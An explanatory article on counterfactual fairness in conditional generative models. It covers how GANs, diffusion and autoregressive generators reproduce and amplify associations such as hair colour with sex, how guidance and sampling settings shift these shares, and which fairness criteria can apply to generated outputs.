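# Removing the dependence of generated samples on a sensitive attribute: counterfactual fairness in conditional generative models

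## What a conditional generator does and which samples are wanted

A conditional generative model produces new images or texts with a property the user requests, such as a photograph of a person with blond hair or a short biography of a nurse. Developers train it on many labelled or captioned examples, from which it learns what usually accompanies that property, and some of these associations are unwelcome. *Breaking the Spurious Causality of Conditional Generation via Fairness Intervention* (Nam, Mo and colleagues, 2022) describes an image generator, BigGAN, trained on CelebA, a public dataset of celebrity photographs, with blondness as the label. When asked for blond people, the generator produced mostly women, although the request did not specify sex.

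Researchers studying fairness in conditional generation try to remove such associations when they involve a sensitive attribute, a characteristic such as sex, race or age for which unequal treatment is a fairness concern. They must first specify which pictures a corrected generator should return.

The chosen attribute A is the one whose value the user requests, and a is the requested value. The correlated attribute X goes together with A in the training data but should not change with the request. The output Y is the generated image or text. Either A or X may be the sensitive attribute. In the BigGAN case, X is sex. *Debiased Counterfactual Generation via Flow Matching from Observations* (Dance, Orbanz and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on the same photographs with the roles reversed, so that A is sex and X is hair colour.

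### What training aims at

Generative modelling starts from a finite set of examples drawn from an unknown probability distribution. Developers adjust the parameters of a neural network until the distribution of its outputs is close to that of the data (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025, *The Principles of Diffusion Models*). A standard measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average over the data of the logarithm of a ratio: an example's probability under the data distribution divided by its probability under the model. Minimising it amounts to choosing the parameters that make the training examples most probable.

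A conditional generator is trained to match the observed conditional distribution P(Y | A=a), which is the distribution of the training examples that have the chosen value a. If most blond people in the training data are women, a generator that returns mostly women when conditioned on blond hair is correctly matching that distribution.

The main families of models pursue this aim by different routes.

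- A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks in competition. The generator turns random noise and a requested label into an image, and the discriminator estimates whether a given pair of image and label comes from the training data or from the generator. Training pushes the generator towards images that the discriminator cannot tell from real ones.
- For a diffusion model, developers add random noise to training images in many small steps and train a network to predict that noise from the noisy image, the step and the requested attribute. To generate, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time. Flow matching is a close relative: the network learns a velocity, a direction and speed of change at each point between noise and data, and the program follows these velocities from noise to a finished image.
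- An autoregressive language model estimates the probability of the next token (a word or piece of a word) given all the tokens before it. It writes by drawing one token, appending it to the text and repeating. The request is simply part of the text that comes first.

All but the GAN are prominent among current systems. *LogicVal* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, classes Qwen-Image as a diffusion model, FLUX.1-dev as a flow-matching model and GPT Image as an autoregressive model. Autoregressive models can generate images because images, like text, can be split into tokens. Google has not published enough about Gemini's image generation to classify it. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes hybrids in which an autoregressive model plans the picture and a diffusion or flow model renders it.

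The choice of model family affects who appears in the generated pictures less than one might expect. *DoubleGen* (Luedtke and Fukumizu, 2025) puts diffusion, flow matching and autoregressive text models into a single scheme, in which each has a loss that training minimises over examples and a procedure for drawing samples from the trained network. Given the same examples, a perfect model of any of these kinds would produce the same distribution.

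### A thousand photographs

In an invented collection of 1,000 photographs, 200 of the 500 women and 50 of the 500 men are blond. The lower half of the table shows how the collection would look with the same numbers of women, men and blond people but no association between sex and hair colour.

| | Women | Men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond, as collected | 200 | 50 | 80% |
| Not blond, as collected | 300 | 450 | 40% |
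| Blond, without the association | 125 | 125 | 50% |
| Not blond, without the association | 375 | 375 | 50% |

A generator that exactly reproduces the distribution of its training data returns 80% women when the request is for blond people and 40% when it is for people who are not blond. Changing only the requested hair colour from not blond to blond therefore doubles the share of women, in a collection where half the people are women.

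Nam and colleagues argue that this is worse than a mere correlation in a dataset. The user's request is an intervention on the generator: one can hold the random noise fixed, change the label and watch the sex of the person in the picture change with it. Inside the generator, then, hair colour really does influence sex, and people who use it may come away believing something similar about the world. (Trained generators often exaggerate the imbalance as well, but the 80% needs no exaggeration.)

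### Two mixtures of the same ingredients

The pictures of blond people fall into two groups, pictures of blond women and pictures of blond men. The observed conditional distribution mixes the two in the proportions found among blond people:

P(Y | A=a) = Σₓ P(Y | A=a, X=x) · P(X=x | A=a)

The sum runs over the values of X. The counterfactual distribution, written P(Y(a)), mixes them in the proportions found in the whole population:

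P(Y(a)) = Σₓ P(Y | A=a, X=x) · P(X=x)

Dance and colleagues base their method on a comparison of these two formulas. Both have the same first factor, which describes what blond women and blond men look like in photographs, and they differ only in the weights. For the invented collection, the first formula gives weights of 200/250 and 50/250, or 80% women, and the second gives 500/1,000 and 500/1,000, or 50%. A generator that follows the second formula needs to draw blond men more often, but it doesn't need to draw any kind of person missing from the data.

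The difference between the two sets of weights depends on the propensity, P(A=a | X=x), which is how often the chosen value occurs among examples with a given value of X. The propensity of being blond is 200/500 = 0.4 for women and 50/500 = 0.1 for men, while 0.25 of the whole collection is blond. By Bayes' rule, a group's population weight divided by its weight among blond people equals 0.25 divided by the group's propensity. This ratio is 0.625 for women and 2.5 for men. Counting each blond woman's photograph 0.625 times and each blond man's 2.5 times gives 125 of each, the numbers in the third row of the table. If the two propensities were equal, the two formulas would give the same weights and no correction would be needed.

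The target is the population share, which need not be one half. Luedtke and Fukumizu ask what celebrity photographs would look like if everyone smiled. By the annotators' labels in CelebA, 65% of smiling faces are female, against 52% of non-smiling faces and 58% of all faces. A generator trained only on the smiling faces is fitted to a distribution that is 65% female, while the counterfactual distribution is 58% female. Smiling faces also wear lipstick more often than the rest (56% against 38%) and earrings more than twice as often (26% against 12%). X can therefore stand for several attributes, in which case the sum runs over all their combinations. An attribute left out of X is not corrected separately.

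Sakurai and Yamanishi (2026), in *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction*, have a similar aim for generators that take both attributes as input. Their target is the joint distribution P(A)·P(X), under which the two attributes are independent, as in the lower half of the table. A user who asks such a generator for a blond man has fixed both A and X, so the mixing weights no longer apply. The remaining problem is that combinations that are rare in the training data tend to come out distorted.

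### The causal reading

The word "counterfactual" comes from causal inference, where P(Y(a)) describes the result of an intervention, such as how the photographs would look if everyone in the population were blond. Such interventions are usually made precise with a structural causal model. *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding* (Chen, Ruan and Zhang, 2026) defines this as a set of observed variables, a set of unobserved background variables with a probability distribution, and an equation for each observed variable that computes its value from other variables. Three equations are enough for the invented collection. The first sets a person's sex from background factors. The second sets hair colour from sex and further background factors, such as fashion in hair dye. The third produces the photograph from sex, hair colour and everything else that affects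 a picture. Drawing the background factors at random and running the equations yields the collection as observed.

The intervention do(A=blond) replaces the second equation with the constant "blond" and leaves the others unchanged. The sexes are still evenly split, so the photographs show 500 blond women and 500 blond men. The potential outcome Y(a) is the photograph of a given person under this altered model. Conditioning on A=blond instead selects the 250 people who are already blond. The two operations produce different results because sex is a confounder, a variable that influences both the chosen attribute and the output.

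No photographs of the altered population exist. Computing P(Y(a)) from the available photographs requires three assumptions, which Dance et al. and Luedtke and Fukumizu both state.

*Consistency* means that a blond person's photograph is the same as it would be under an intervention that makes them blond. *Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference*, a tutorial for epidemiologists, adds that the exposure must not have several versions with different effects. If natural and bleached blond hair look different in photographs, "blond" is too vague a description of the intervention.

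*No unmeasured confounding* means that, among people with the same X, those who have the chosen value do not differ systematically in their potential outcomes from those who lack it. Among women, the 200 who are blond must look, apart from their hair, like the other 300. If the blond women are younger on average, their photographs do not accurately show how all 500 women would look as blondes, and X must also include age. If such a variable was not recorded, the data may be consistent with several answers.

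*Positivity* requires that every value of X occur together with the chosen value of A, so that the propensity is never zero. The invented collection meets this condition, with propensities of 0.4 and 0.1. If it had no photographs of blond men, the formula would still give them half the weight, with no examples to draw on. Even in the collection as it is, the 50 photographs of blond men have to supply half of the target.

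To derive the second mixture formula, we first split the population by sex, which makes P(Y(a)) the average of P(Y(a) | X=x) over P(x). If there is no unmeasured confounding, the potential outcomes of all women have the same distribution as those of the blond women, so P(Y(a) | A=a, X=x) can replace P(Y(a) | X=x). Positivity ensures that the population includes blond women. By consistency, their potential outcomes are their actual photographs, so Y can replace Y(a). The resulting formula contains only observable quantities.

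Some applications need the causal reading. Luedtke and Fukumizu describe a policymaker who wants to see what medical records would look like if every patient received a new treatment. While the treatment was scarce, doctors gave it mainly to sicker patients, who also tended to do worse on it. A generator trained on the treated patients' records would therefore make the treatment look worse than it is. If the records omit some of what made those patients sicker, a generator corrected for this selection will still produce misleading records.

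### The same formula without an intervention

A fairness application may not need the distribution that an intervention would produce. It is hard to define an intervention on sex or race, and whether they can count as causes at all is an old dispute. *Causal Diagrams*, another epidemiological guide, cites the statistician Paul Holland's slogan "no causation without manipulation" and the reply that the effects of things nobody can manipulate may still be of scientific interest. Dance and colleagues point out that the second mixture formula is still the right target for someone who wants images with A=a and wants X to keep its population distribution, even where the causal relation between A and X is unclear or X misses some confounders. The result may then differ from the distribution that an intervention on A would produce.

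The two can differ widely, as the invented collection shows. Suppose the user now requests women, so that A is sex and X is hair colour. In the collection, 40% of women are blond, compared with 25% of the whole population. Sex influences hair colour in the causal model above, so an intervention that made everyone a woman would leave the hair equation unchanged and yield 40% blondes, the same share as the uncorrected generator. The mixture formula gives 25%. Someone who objects that the generator produces too many blondes when asked for women wants the 25%, and the causal model gives no reason to reject that preference.

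Survey researchers use the same arithmetic with no intervention in mind. *A causal inference framework for poststratification* illustrates the parallel using a Korean cohort of 10,030 adults, reweighting the smoking figures to the age and sex shares of the national census. Under this reading, the formula no longer requires consistency or the absence of unmeasured confounders. It still requires positivity and correct labels for X. It also requires a reason for choosing the population shares over others, and that reason cannot be derived from any probability formula.

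### Not a second version of the same person

The counterfactual distribution P(Y(a)) determines how often each kind of image appears, but not which image corresponds to which person. Its samples are easy to mistake for unit-level counterfactuals, which change one attribute of a given image and keep everything that does not depend on it. Dance and colleagues say explicitly that their samples are not unit-level counterfactuals, even though their method edits observed images with a learned flow.

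Suppose that 40% of the men wear beards, whatever their hair colour. One editing rule turns every man blond and leaves his facial hair unchanged. Another turns every man blond and moves the beards to a different 40%. The two rules can produce collections with the same distribution, but only the first looks like a faithful edit of each man. Choosing between them requires an assumption about how the same person would look with each hair colour, which no dataset of ordinary photographs can test. Luedtke and Fukumizu print the outputs of a conventional and a corrected generator in pairs, but the images in each pair share a random seed and do not show the same person.

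## How training data and sampling put the association into the outputs

A generator that returns 80% women when asked for blond people learned that proportion by minimizing its training loss, even though no term in the loss refers to sex. Some generators return a more imbalanced mixture than their training data contain. Sampling settings can cause part of this excess.

### Why training copies the proportions

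Suppose that a simple model of the invented collection already draws perfect blond women and perfect blond men, and that training only has to settle the probability q of drawing a woman. Of the 250 blond photographs, 80% show women. The average loss per photograph under maximum likelihood is therefore

−0.8 · log q − 0.2 · log(1 − q)

plus terms that do not depend on q. With natural logarithms, q = 0.5 gives a loss of 0.693 and q = 0.8 gives 0.500, the lowest possible value. An autoregressive language model faces the same arithmetic at every token. If 80% of the training texts with a certain beginning continue with "she", a predicted probability of 0.8 for "she" minimises the loss.

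A diffusion model reaches the same result by averaging. Training minimises the squared error in the network's prediction of the noise in an image. The best prediction is therefore the mean noise over all the blond training photographs that could have produced the noisy image, weighted by how probable each one is. When the noise hides almost everything, women make up 80% of these photographs, so the prediction is weighted towards them. As the noise falls, the image becomes more consistent with one sex, and the weight of the other shrinks to zero. A sampler that follows these predictions without error generates a woman in 80% of its runs.

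In a GAN, training against the discriminator pushes the generator to match the proportions in the training data. If 80% of the blond people in that data are women but the generator draws blond men and women equally often, the best possible discriminator gives a picture of a blond man a probability of 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5) = 0.29 of being real, and a picture of a blond woman 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5) = 0.62. The generator can lower its loss by drawing more women, until both probabilities equal one half.

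*CoInD* (Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) proves that a diffusion model's loss reaches its minimum only if the model's distribution equals the training distribution for every set of attributes that a user might request. When the request specifies only A=a, that distribution is a mixture over the values of X with weights P(X=x | A=a). The population weights P(X=x) do not appear in the loss, so a larger network or more data of the same kind will not bring the outputs closer to them.

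A single request can carry many associations at once. Luedtke and Fukumizu compare the 78,080 smiling faces in CelebA with the 84,690 that do not smile:

| Attribute | Smiling | Not smiling | All faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 56% | 38% | 47% |
| Makeup | 47% | 30% | 38% |
| Female (annotators' label) | 65% | 52% | 58% |
| Earrings | 26% | 12% | 19% |
| No beard | 88% | 79% | 83% |
| Blond | 18% | 12% | 15% |

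A faithful generator of smiling faces therefore puts makeup on 47% of them, compared with 38% in the population. The gap behind the BigGAN example is wider than any of these. Men make up 42% of all the faces but, according to Nam and colleagues, only 5.72% of the blond ones.

### From correlation to effect

After training, the requested hair colour influences the sex of the person the generator produces. Nam and colleagues call this *spurious causality*. The influence is real in the generator, and "spurious" refers to the mistaken conclusion a user might draw that hair colour affects sex in people.

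Their GANs also exaggerated the imbalances in the training data. Men appeared in 3.97% of the blond pictures BigGAN generated, about a third less than the 5.85% in real blond photographs. Both figures come from the same classifier, which counts slightly more men in the real photographs than the labels do. People with eyeglasses fell from 1.85% to 0.88% of the blond pictures, and people without lipstick from 17.61% to 11.04%. The most extreme case was a version of Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green. The rarer colour made up 20% of the training images in each class but only 0.16% of the generated ones. In maximum likelihood training, the loss grows without limit as the model's probability for some kind of training image approaches zero. GAN training has no such term, which may explain why rare groups disappear so easily from a GAN's outputs.

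### Attributes that are independent in the data

If correlated data were the whole problem, a generator trained on independent attributes should treat them separately. Gaudi and colleagues tested this with a Colored MNIST of ten digits and ten colours, which allows 100 combinations. They trained a diffusion model on each of three versions of the data:

- *Uniform support*: all 100 combinations occur equally often.
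- *Non-uniform support*: all combinations occur, but nearly every digit has two favoured colours that together cover about half of its images.
- *Partial support*: only the favoured combinations occur, 19 of the 100, although every digit and every colour still appears somewhere.

Attributes were blanked out at random during training, so one network learned to predict noise given both a digit and a colour, either one alone, or neither.

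They then requested combinations, such as a cyan 4, in two ways. Joint sampling gives the network both attributes together. Marginal sampling adds the prediction for "4" to the prediction for "cyan" and subtracts the prediction made with neither attribute. This sum is justified if digit and colour are independent given the image, that is, if P(digit, colour | image) = P(digit | image) · P(colour | image). A gap between the results of the two methods suggests that the equation does not hold for the distribution the network learned.

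The conformity score is the percentage of outputs in which a separate classifier finds both requested attributes. A more direct check used the diffusion model itself as a classifier. An attribute value receives a high probability if it helps the network accurately predict the noise added to a real image. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal, then measured the difference between the left and right sides of the equation.

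| Measure | Uniform support | Non-uniform support | Partial support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity, joint sampling | 99.98 | 99.98 | 33.14 |
| Conformity, marginal sampling | 98.15 | 86.10 | 7.40 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.16 | 0.30 | 2.75 |

The model trained with non-uniform support can draw almost every combination when it receives both attributes. However, its prediction for "4" alone is biased towards the colours most common for 4s in its training data, and this bias works against the request for cyan. The model trained with partial support usually fails at combinations missing from its training data, even when it receives both attributes.

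The result for uniform support is less expected, because the network still violates the equation slightly even though digit and colour are independent in those data. Some of the gap between 99.98 and 98.15 could come from the sampler, since adding predictions at every noise level is not exact even with a perfect network. But a penalty on dependence during training, which Gaudi and colleagues propose, closes almost the whole gap with the same sampler, so the network probably causes most of it. One of the reported Jensen–Shannon divergences is 2.75, although the measure normally cannot exceed 1 bit, or 0.69 in natural units. The paper does not explain this, so the divergences are best read as a ranking.

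Gaudi and colleagues also had the model trained with non-uniform support generate 4s of any colour. They measured colour variety by entropy, which is 3.32 bits when ten colours are equally frequent. The outputs had an entropy of 1.71 bits. The colour frequencies given in the paper imply about 3 bits for the training images of a 4, so this diffusion model's outputs were also much less varied than its data.

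### What guidance adds

Classifier-free guidance can narrow the outputs of a diffusion model further. At each step, the program computes one noise prediction with the request and one without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = prediction(a) + w · [prediction(a) − prediction(no request)]

The guidance weight w is zero when guidance is off. Users raise it to get cleaner images that follow the prompt more closely, but this makes the images less diverse.

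In the idealised account, guidance samples from a distribution proportional to P(Y | A=a)^(1+w) / P(Y)^w. For the invented collection, P(woman | blond) = 0.8 and P(woman) = 0.5. Applying the formula to sex alone with w = 1 gives

women: 0.8² / 0.5 = 1.28
men: 0.2² / 0.5 = 0.08

and a share of women of 1.28/1.36, or about 94%. Each unit of w multiplies the odds of a woman by the ratio of the two propensities, 0.4/0.1 = 4. The odds go from 4 to 1 without guidance to 16 to 1 at w = 1 and 64 to 1 at w = 2, which is 98.5% women. If the propensities were equal, guidance would leave the shares alone. For the real CelebA shares, the same calculation with w = 1 reduces men from 5.7% of blond faces to about 0.5%.

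The guidance formula widens the gap between the share of men in pictures for a given prompt and their share in unprompted pictures, which need not be one half. Suppose that men appear in 70% of a model's unprompted pictures and, without guidance, in 60% of its pictures of some occupation. At w = 1, the share of men in the pictures of that occupation drops to 49%.

Real guidance only approximates this calculation, which treats sex as the only visible feature of a picture. A finished photograph also shows the hair, so the probability of "blond" given the photograph is close to 1 for blond men and blond women alike. Applying the idealised formula to whole photographs therefore leaves the share at 80%. The exaggeration can enter earlier in sampling, at noise levels where the person's sex is already partly discernible but the hair colour is not.

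The program follows the guided prediction at every noise level, but this does not generally produce the idealised distribution. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) demonstrates this with two well-separated clusters of points. When the request picks out one cluster, the idealised formula returns it almost unchanged. Two standard samplers returned distributions of a different shape, even with an exact calculation in place of the trained network. The distortion may be smaller for large images. *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) cites a proof that guidance recovers the ordinary conditional distribution as the number of dimensions approaches infinity.

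For an actual image generator, the shift has to be measured. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) splits the error in a group's share into two parts. *Model bias* is the distance from the target at a reference guidance setting, and *guidance bias* is the further change when the user moves to another setting. In the idealised example with a target of 50%, the model bias is 30 percentage points and the guidance bias at w = 1 is 14. In the text-to-image model FLUX.2, the imbalance grew with the guidance scale. A version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned for balance at one scale drifted away from its target at others, so a fairness result at a single scale is weak evidence of what users will get.

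### Step counts and added noise

In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) varied only the sampling settings of trained diffusion models. They measured ρ, the share of images that fit the association, such as men among pictures of lawyers. If ρ is higher in the outputs than in the training data, the generator has amplified the association.

Roos and colleagues' simplest dataset, Biased MNIST, gives each digit a usual background colour, while Multi-Color MNIST gives each digit a usual colour for each half of the background. In BFFHQ, a dataset of faces, most young people are women and most old people are men. (Their text gives ρ for BFFHQ as 0.95, but some of their figures give 0.995, as does the 2025 paper *Diffusing DeBias* by Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues.) Roos and colleagues also asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for portrait photos of a lawyer and used a vision-language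 model to judge whether each person was male. They did not estimate ρ for lawyers in Stable Diffusion's training data, so this experiment can show changes but not amplification.

On BFFHQ and a two-digit version of Biased MNIST, ρ rose with the guidance weight. It was below the training value with low weights and few steps, and above it with high weights. With ten digits and a weight of 12, however, the usual colours became more dominant for the digits 0 to 5 but rarer for 6 to 9, and the grey background of the 9 disappeared. Roos and colleagues attribute this to guidance moving images away from the average of all the background colours, which is grey, and towards pure colours such as red and green.

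More sampling steps also raised ρ. For the lawyers, it rose from 0.949 to 0.987 as the steps increased from 6 to 250, so the share of people not classified as men fell from about 5% to about 1%. Even the smallest sample, 673 usable images at 250 steps, has a sampling error of less than one percentage point either way. An automatic image-quality score levelled off early while ρ kept rising. In one experiment on Biased MNIST, ρ ranged from 0.46 to 0.74 with little visible change in the digits. The paper gives conflicting descriptions of the training data for that experiment, so the figures show how far ρ can move but not whether it exceeded the training value. However, changing the number of steps in a standard diffusion sampler did not amplify the bias on BFFHQ.

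Some samplers add fresh noise between denoising steps, and ρ was also higher when they added more. In the small models, the number of steps affected ρ only when the sampler added noise, but in Stable Diffusion it did so even without added noise. In the Biased MNIST runs, where generation started at noise level 80, noise added above level 40 or below level 5 made almost no difference. The background colour forms between those two levels, and an observer can often guess it once the noise has fallen to about level 15.

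Roos and colleagues expected that adding noise to the deterministic path would produce more of the rare images, but it produced fewer. They think this is because most paths from noise to image end at a common combination, so a random jump is more likely to land on such a path than to leave it, but they have not tested this directly. In theory, a perfect network with infinitely small steps would give the same proportions with or without added noise, so the differences must come from errors in the network, the finite steps or both. They suggest that using a very large number of steps comes closest to the distribution the model has learned. If so, a sampler with few steps partly masks an imbalance that remains in the network.

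### Captions that do not match the prompts

A claim that a model amplifies bias depends on what its outputs are compared with. Ciranni and colleagues argue that diffusion models trained on data with ρ of at least 0.95 learn mainly the biased distribution, and two annotators who screened the generated images confirmed the bias. But a model that reproduced the training distribution exactly would also produce at least 95% biased images, so this observation alone does not establish amplification.

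The comparison is harder for text-to-image models, because people write prompts differently from the captions in the training data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, examined 62 occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 and in LAION, the public collection of captioned web images on which developers trained them. For each occupation they took 500 training images whose captions named it and generated 500 images from each of four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They defined amplification as

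|% women generated − 50| − |% women in training images − 50|

and found an average of 12.57 percentage points for version 1.4.

Almost 60% of the captions include a word for the person's sex, and such words are more common when that sex is unusual for the job. Among mechanics, they appear in 68% of the captions for women but only 30% of those for men. Women are therefore scarcer in the images whose captions lack a gender word, and a prompt that says just "mechanic" resembles those captions. Similarly, women make up 10% of the generated engineers, the same share as among training images of engineers whose captions don't mention sex. The result looks like strong amplification when compared with all the training images of engineers, where women make up 25%.

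Seshadri and colleagues then made the texts progressively more alike:

| Training images and prompts compared | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions closest in wording to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Closest captions, without gender words | 4.35 |
| Training captions reused as prompts | 0.68 |
| Reused captions, only those without gender words | 2.05 |

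The 0.68 makes the model look better than it is, because a caption that states the person's sex leaves almost no room for error. Without those captions the figure is 2.05, and both values differ significantly from zero. For short prompts like those people actually write, 4.35 points remain, and the amount depends heavily on the wording. It is 1.11 for the prompt about a face and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of", the wording that Roos and colleagues used for their lawyers. These averages omit occupations in which the majority sex switched between the training images and the outputs.

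Guidance may account for part of the remaining amplification. A short prompt leaves the person's sex open, so guidance has more to exaggerate than with a detailed caption, which largely determines who is in the picture. A mismatch in wording cannot explain the amplification in BigGAN or on Biased MNIST, because those models are sampled with the same class labels they were trained on. The correction also does not make the outputs balanced, since a model with no amplification would still draw women in only 10% of its pictures of engineers.

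## Which fairness criteria fit a generator and who sets the target

Most fairness criteria in machine learning were made for programs that predict something about a person, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) calls such a prediction fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different demographic group. A generator produces synthetic people instead of predictions about real ones, so some of these criteria lose their meaning and others need a new definition. None of them specifies what share of the generated people should be women.

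### Counterfactual fairness for predictions

Let S be a person's sensitive attribute, W the other recorded features, U the background factors that nobody recorded, and D the prediction. A structural causal model links them. The prediction is counterfactually fair if, for every person with S=s and W=w, every other value s′ and every possible prediction d,

P(D(S←s) = d | W=w, S=s) = P(D(S←s′) = d | W=w, S=s)

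where D(S←s′) is the prediction after an intervention that sets S to s′. Both sides condition on the same evidence, so they concern the same person. Computing the right-hand side takes three steps. One infers from the evidence what U is likely to be, replaces the equation for S with the constant s′, and recomputes W and D from the altered model.

Kusner and colleagues give an example from car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. In a simple linear version, a driver's liking for red is W = S + U, where U is aggressiveness and S is 1 for members of the group and 0 for others. An insurer that bases premiums on W alone charges members of the group more for the same driving. A premium based on W − S depends only on U, so it would stay the same if S changed. Hiding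 race from the insurer would prevent this correction, because computing W − S requires S.

A weaker condition would require only that the average prediction stay the same when an intervention changes S. Kusner and colleagues reject it because a program could meet it while strongly favouring half of the individuals and strongly disfavouring the other half. Their own condition depends on assumptions that no one can fully check with data, because infinitely many sets of structural equations fit the same observations, even those from experiments.

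### What a generator lacks

In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) examine thirteen established fairness criteria and conclude that none can determine which people a model should invent. The difficulty is clearest with *equalised odds* and *accuracy parity*. Equalised odds requires that people with the same true outcome receive positive predictions at the same rate in every group, and accuracy parity requires the same share of correct predictions in each group. An invented nurse has no true outcome and no true sex, so no single picture of a nurse is wrong because of the sex it shows, and there are no error rates to compare.

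*Fairness through unawareness* only forbids using the sensitive attribute as an input. The criterion is still well defined for a generator, but it is useless here because the generator that returns 80% women for "blond" never received sex as an input.

Accuracy parity still applies in a restricted form, because a request determines the correct answer for the attributes it names. If a user asks for a blond man and the picture shows a dark-haired one, the generator has made a mistake, and an evaluator can compare how often this happens for men and for women. This comparison doesn't measure how often each sex appears when the request doesn't specify sex.

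*Demographic parity* requires the same rate of positive decisions in every group. Zheng and colleagues argue that it cannot apply to a prompt such as "a CEO in the United States", which does not divide people into groups. Several prompts together can define groups, however. For example, if the prompts request different hair colours, one can compare the share of women in the outputs for each colour.

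That comparison also reverses the roles in Kusner and colleagues' definition of counterfactual fairness, which intervenes on the sensitive attribute and checks the prediction. Nam and colleagues point out that they instead intervene on the requested class and check the sensitive attribute in the pictures. Methods for counterfactual fairness therefore do not transfer directly to their problem.

### Three criteria on the running example

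*Independence* requires that the correlated attribute X have the same distribution for every requested value a. In the example of the invented collection of 1,000 photographs, the generator must return the same share of women whether the user asks for blond people or people who are not blond. Independence does not specify what that share should be, so a generator that returns 90% women for both requests satisfies it.

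*Target matching* requires that the distribution of X equal a stated target for each request. It implies independence if the target is the same for all requests, but the target can also differ between them. One target that Nam and colleagues allow is the distribution of X among training examples with the same label. A generator that meets this target doesn't exaggerate the association between X and the label in the training data, but it still reproduces that association.

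| Share of women for "blond" and "not blond" | Independence | Target of 50% for both | Target equal to the training shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 40% | fails | missed | met |
| 90% and 90% | holds | missed | missed |
| 50% and 50% | holds | met | missed |

*Unit-level consistency*, the criterion closest to counterfactual fairness, requires everything the sensitive attribute does not cause to stay the same when that attribute is changed. One can test a generator for this by holding the random noise fixed, changing the request from "a woman" to "a man" and comparing the two pictures. Pose, lighting and background should stay the same. Hair colour should too, unless the causal model includes an effect of sex on it.

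Suppose that hair colour should stay the same when the requested sex changes, and that the same 1,000 draws of noise yield 250 blond women under one request and 250 blond men under the other. Hair colour is then independent of sex. If the same 250 draws are blond in both cases, the generator is also consistent. If the blond men come from 250 other draws, hair colour changes in half of the pairs. A user who requests one picture at a time would not notice, but the difference matters to someone who edits a portrait or compares reference letters for two applicants who differ only in sex.

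Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) argue in *Position: Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* that generative systems rarely have this consistency. Models pick up sensitive attributes from names, hobbies or visual cues, and their tone or style of reasoning shifts when the stated identity changes. Their outputs also vary at random. If the random seed varies along with the identity, a test cannot separate the effect of identity from random variation, so Vladimirova et al. recommend paired prompts with controlled seeds.

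### When independence and intervention part ways

Independence often gives the same result as an intervention do(A=a). If the target is the population share of X, the two disagree only when A influences X, as in the earlier request for women, where sex influenced hair colour:

| Causal relation between A and X | Distribution of X after do(A=a) | Distribution of X under independence |
|---|---|---|
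| X influences A | population shares | population shares |
| A third factor influences both | population shares | population shares |
| A influences X | shares observed among cases with A=a | population shares |

Whether to prefer the right-hand column, the target that Dance and colleagues use, depends on the attribute.

Suppose 70% of 80-year-olds but only 15% of all adults have grey hair. Age causes grey hair, so under an intervention on age, 70% of the generated 80-year-olds still have it. Independence would reduce this to 15%, which few people would call fairer. Now suppose a society has equal numbers of working women and men, and 10% of the women and 20% of the men are managers. If sex influences promotion, for example through prejudiced employers, an intervention on sex also preserves the association, and 10% of the women generated for "a woman at work" are managers. Independence raises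 this to 15%, the share among all workers.

The two cases have the same causal diagram, an arrow from A to X. The difference between them is a value judgement about whether the outputs may repeat the process behind the arrow. Most people accept ageing as a reason for grey hair in a picture, but many do not accept prejudice as a reason for showing fewer women as managers. Kusner and colleagues allow for such judgements in prediction with path-specific variants of their criterion, which forbid the sensitive attribute's influence along some causal paths and permit it along others. A generator's developer could likewise remove the attribute's association with occupation and keep its association with height.

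### Does counterfactual fairness amount to demographic parity?

Unit-level consistency is much harder to check than independence, so it would be useful if independence guaranteed it. A dispute about predictors is relevant to whether it does.

*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) gives two proofs. The first shows that if the background factors U are independent of the sensitive attribute S, a counterfactually fair predictor has the same distribution of predictions in every group, which is demographic parity. The second starts from any predictor that satisfies parity, takes its output as the estimate of U, and defines a new predictor that returns U. Changing S in this model does not change U, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair. Rosenblatt and Witter conclude that elaborate causal modeling adds little.

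Ricardo Silva, a co-author of the 2017 definition, rejects the second proof in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). He objects that calling a number a background factor does not make it a cause of anything in the world. His counterexample gives each person two potential test scores, the one they would get as a member of group 0 and the one they would get as a member of group 1. Both scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. A program that predicts success from the actual score satisfies parity because the scores have the same distribution in both groups.

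A member of group 0 with a score of 1 would, as a member of group 1, have a score drawn from a normal distribution with mean ρ and variance 1 − ρ². For ρ = 0.5, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so the prediction would probably change. It is certain to stay the same only if ρ = 1. Nobody takes the test as a member of both groups, so ρ cannot be determined from any data, even experimental data.

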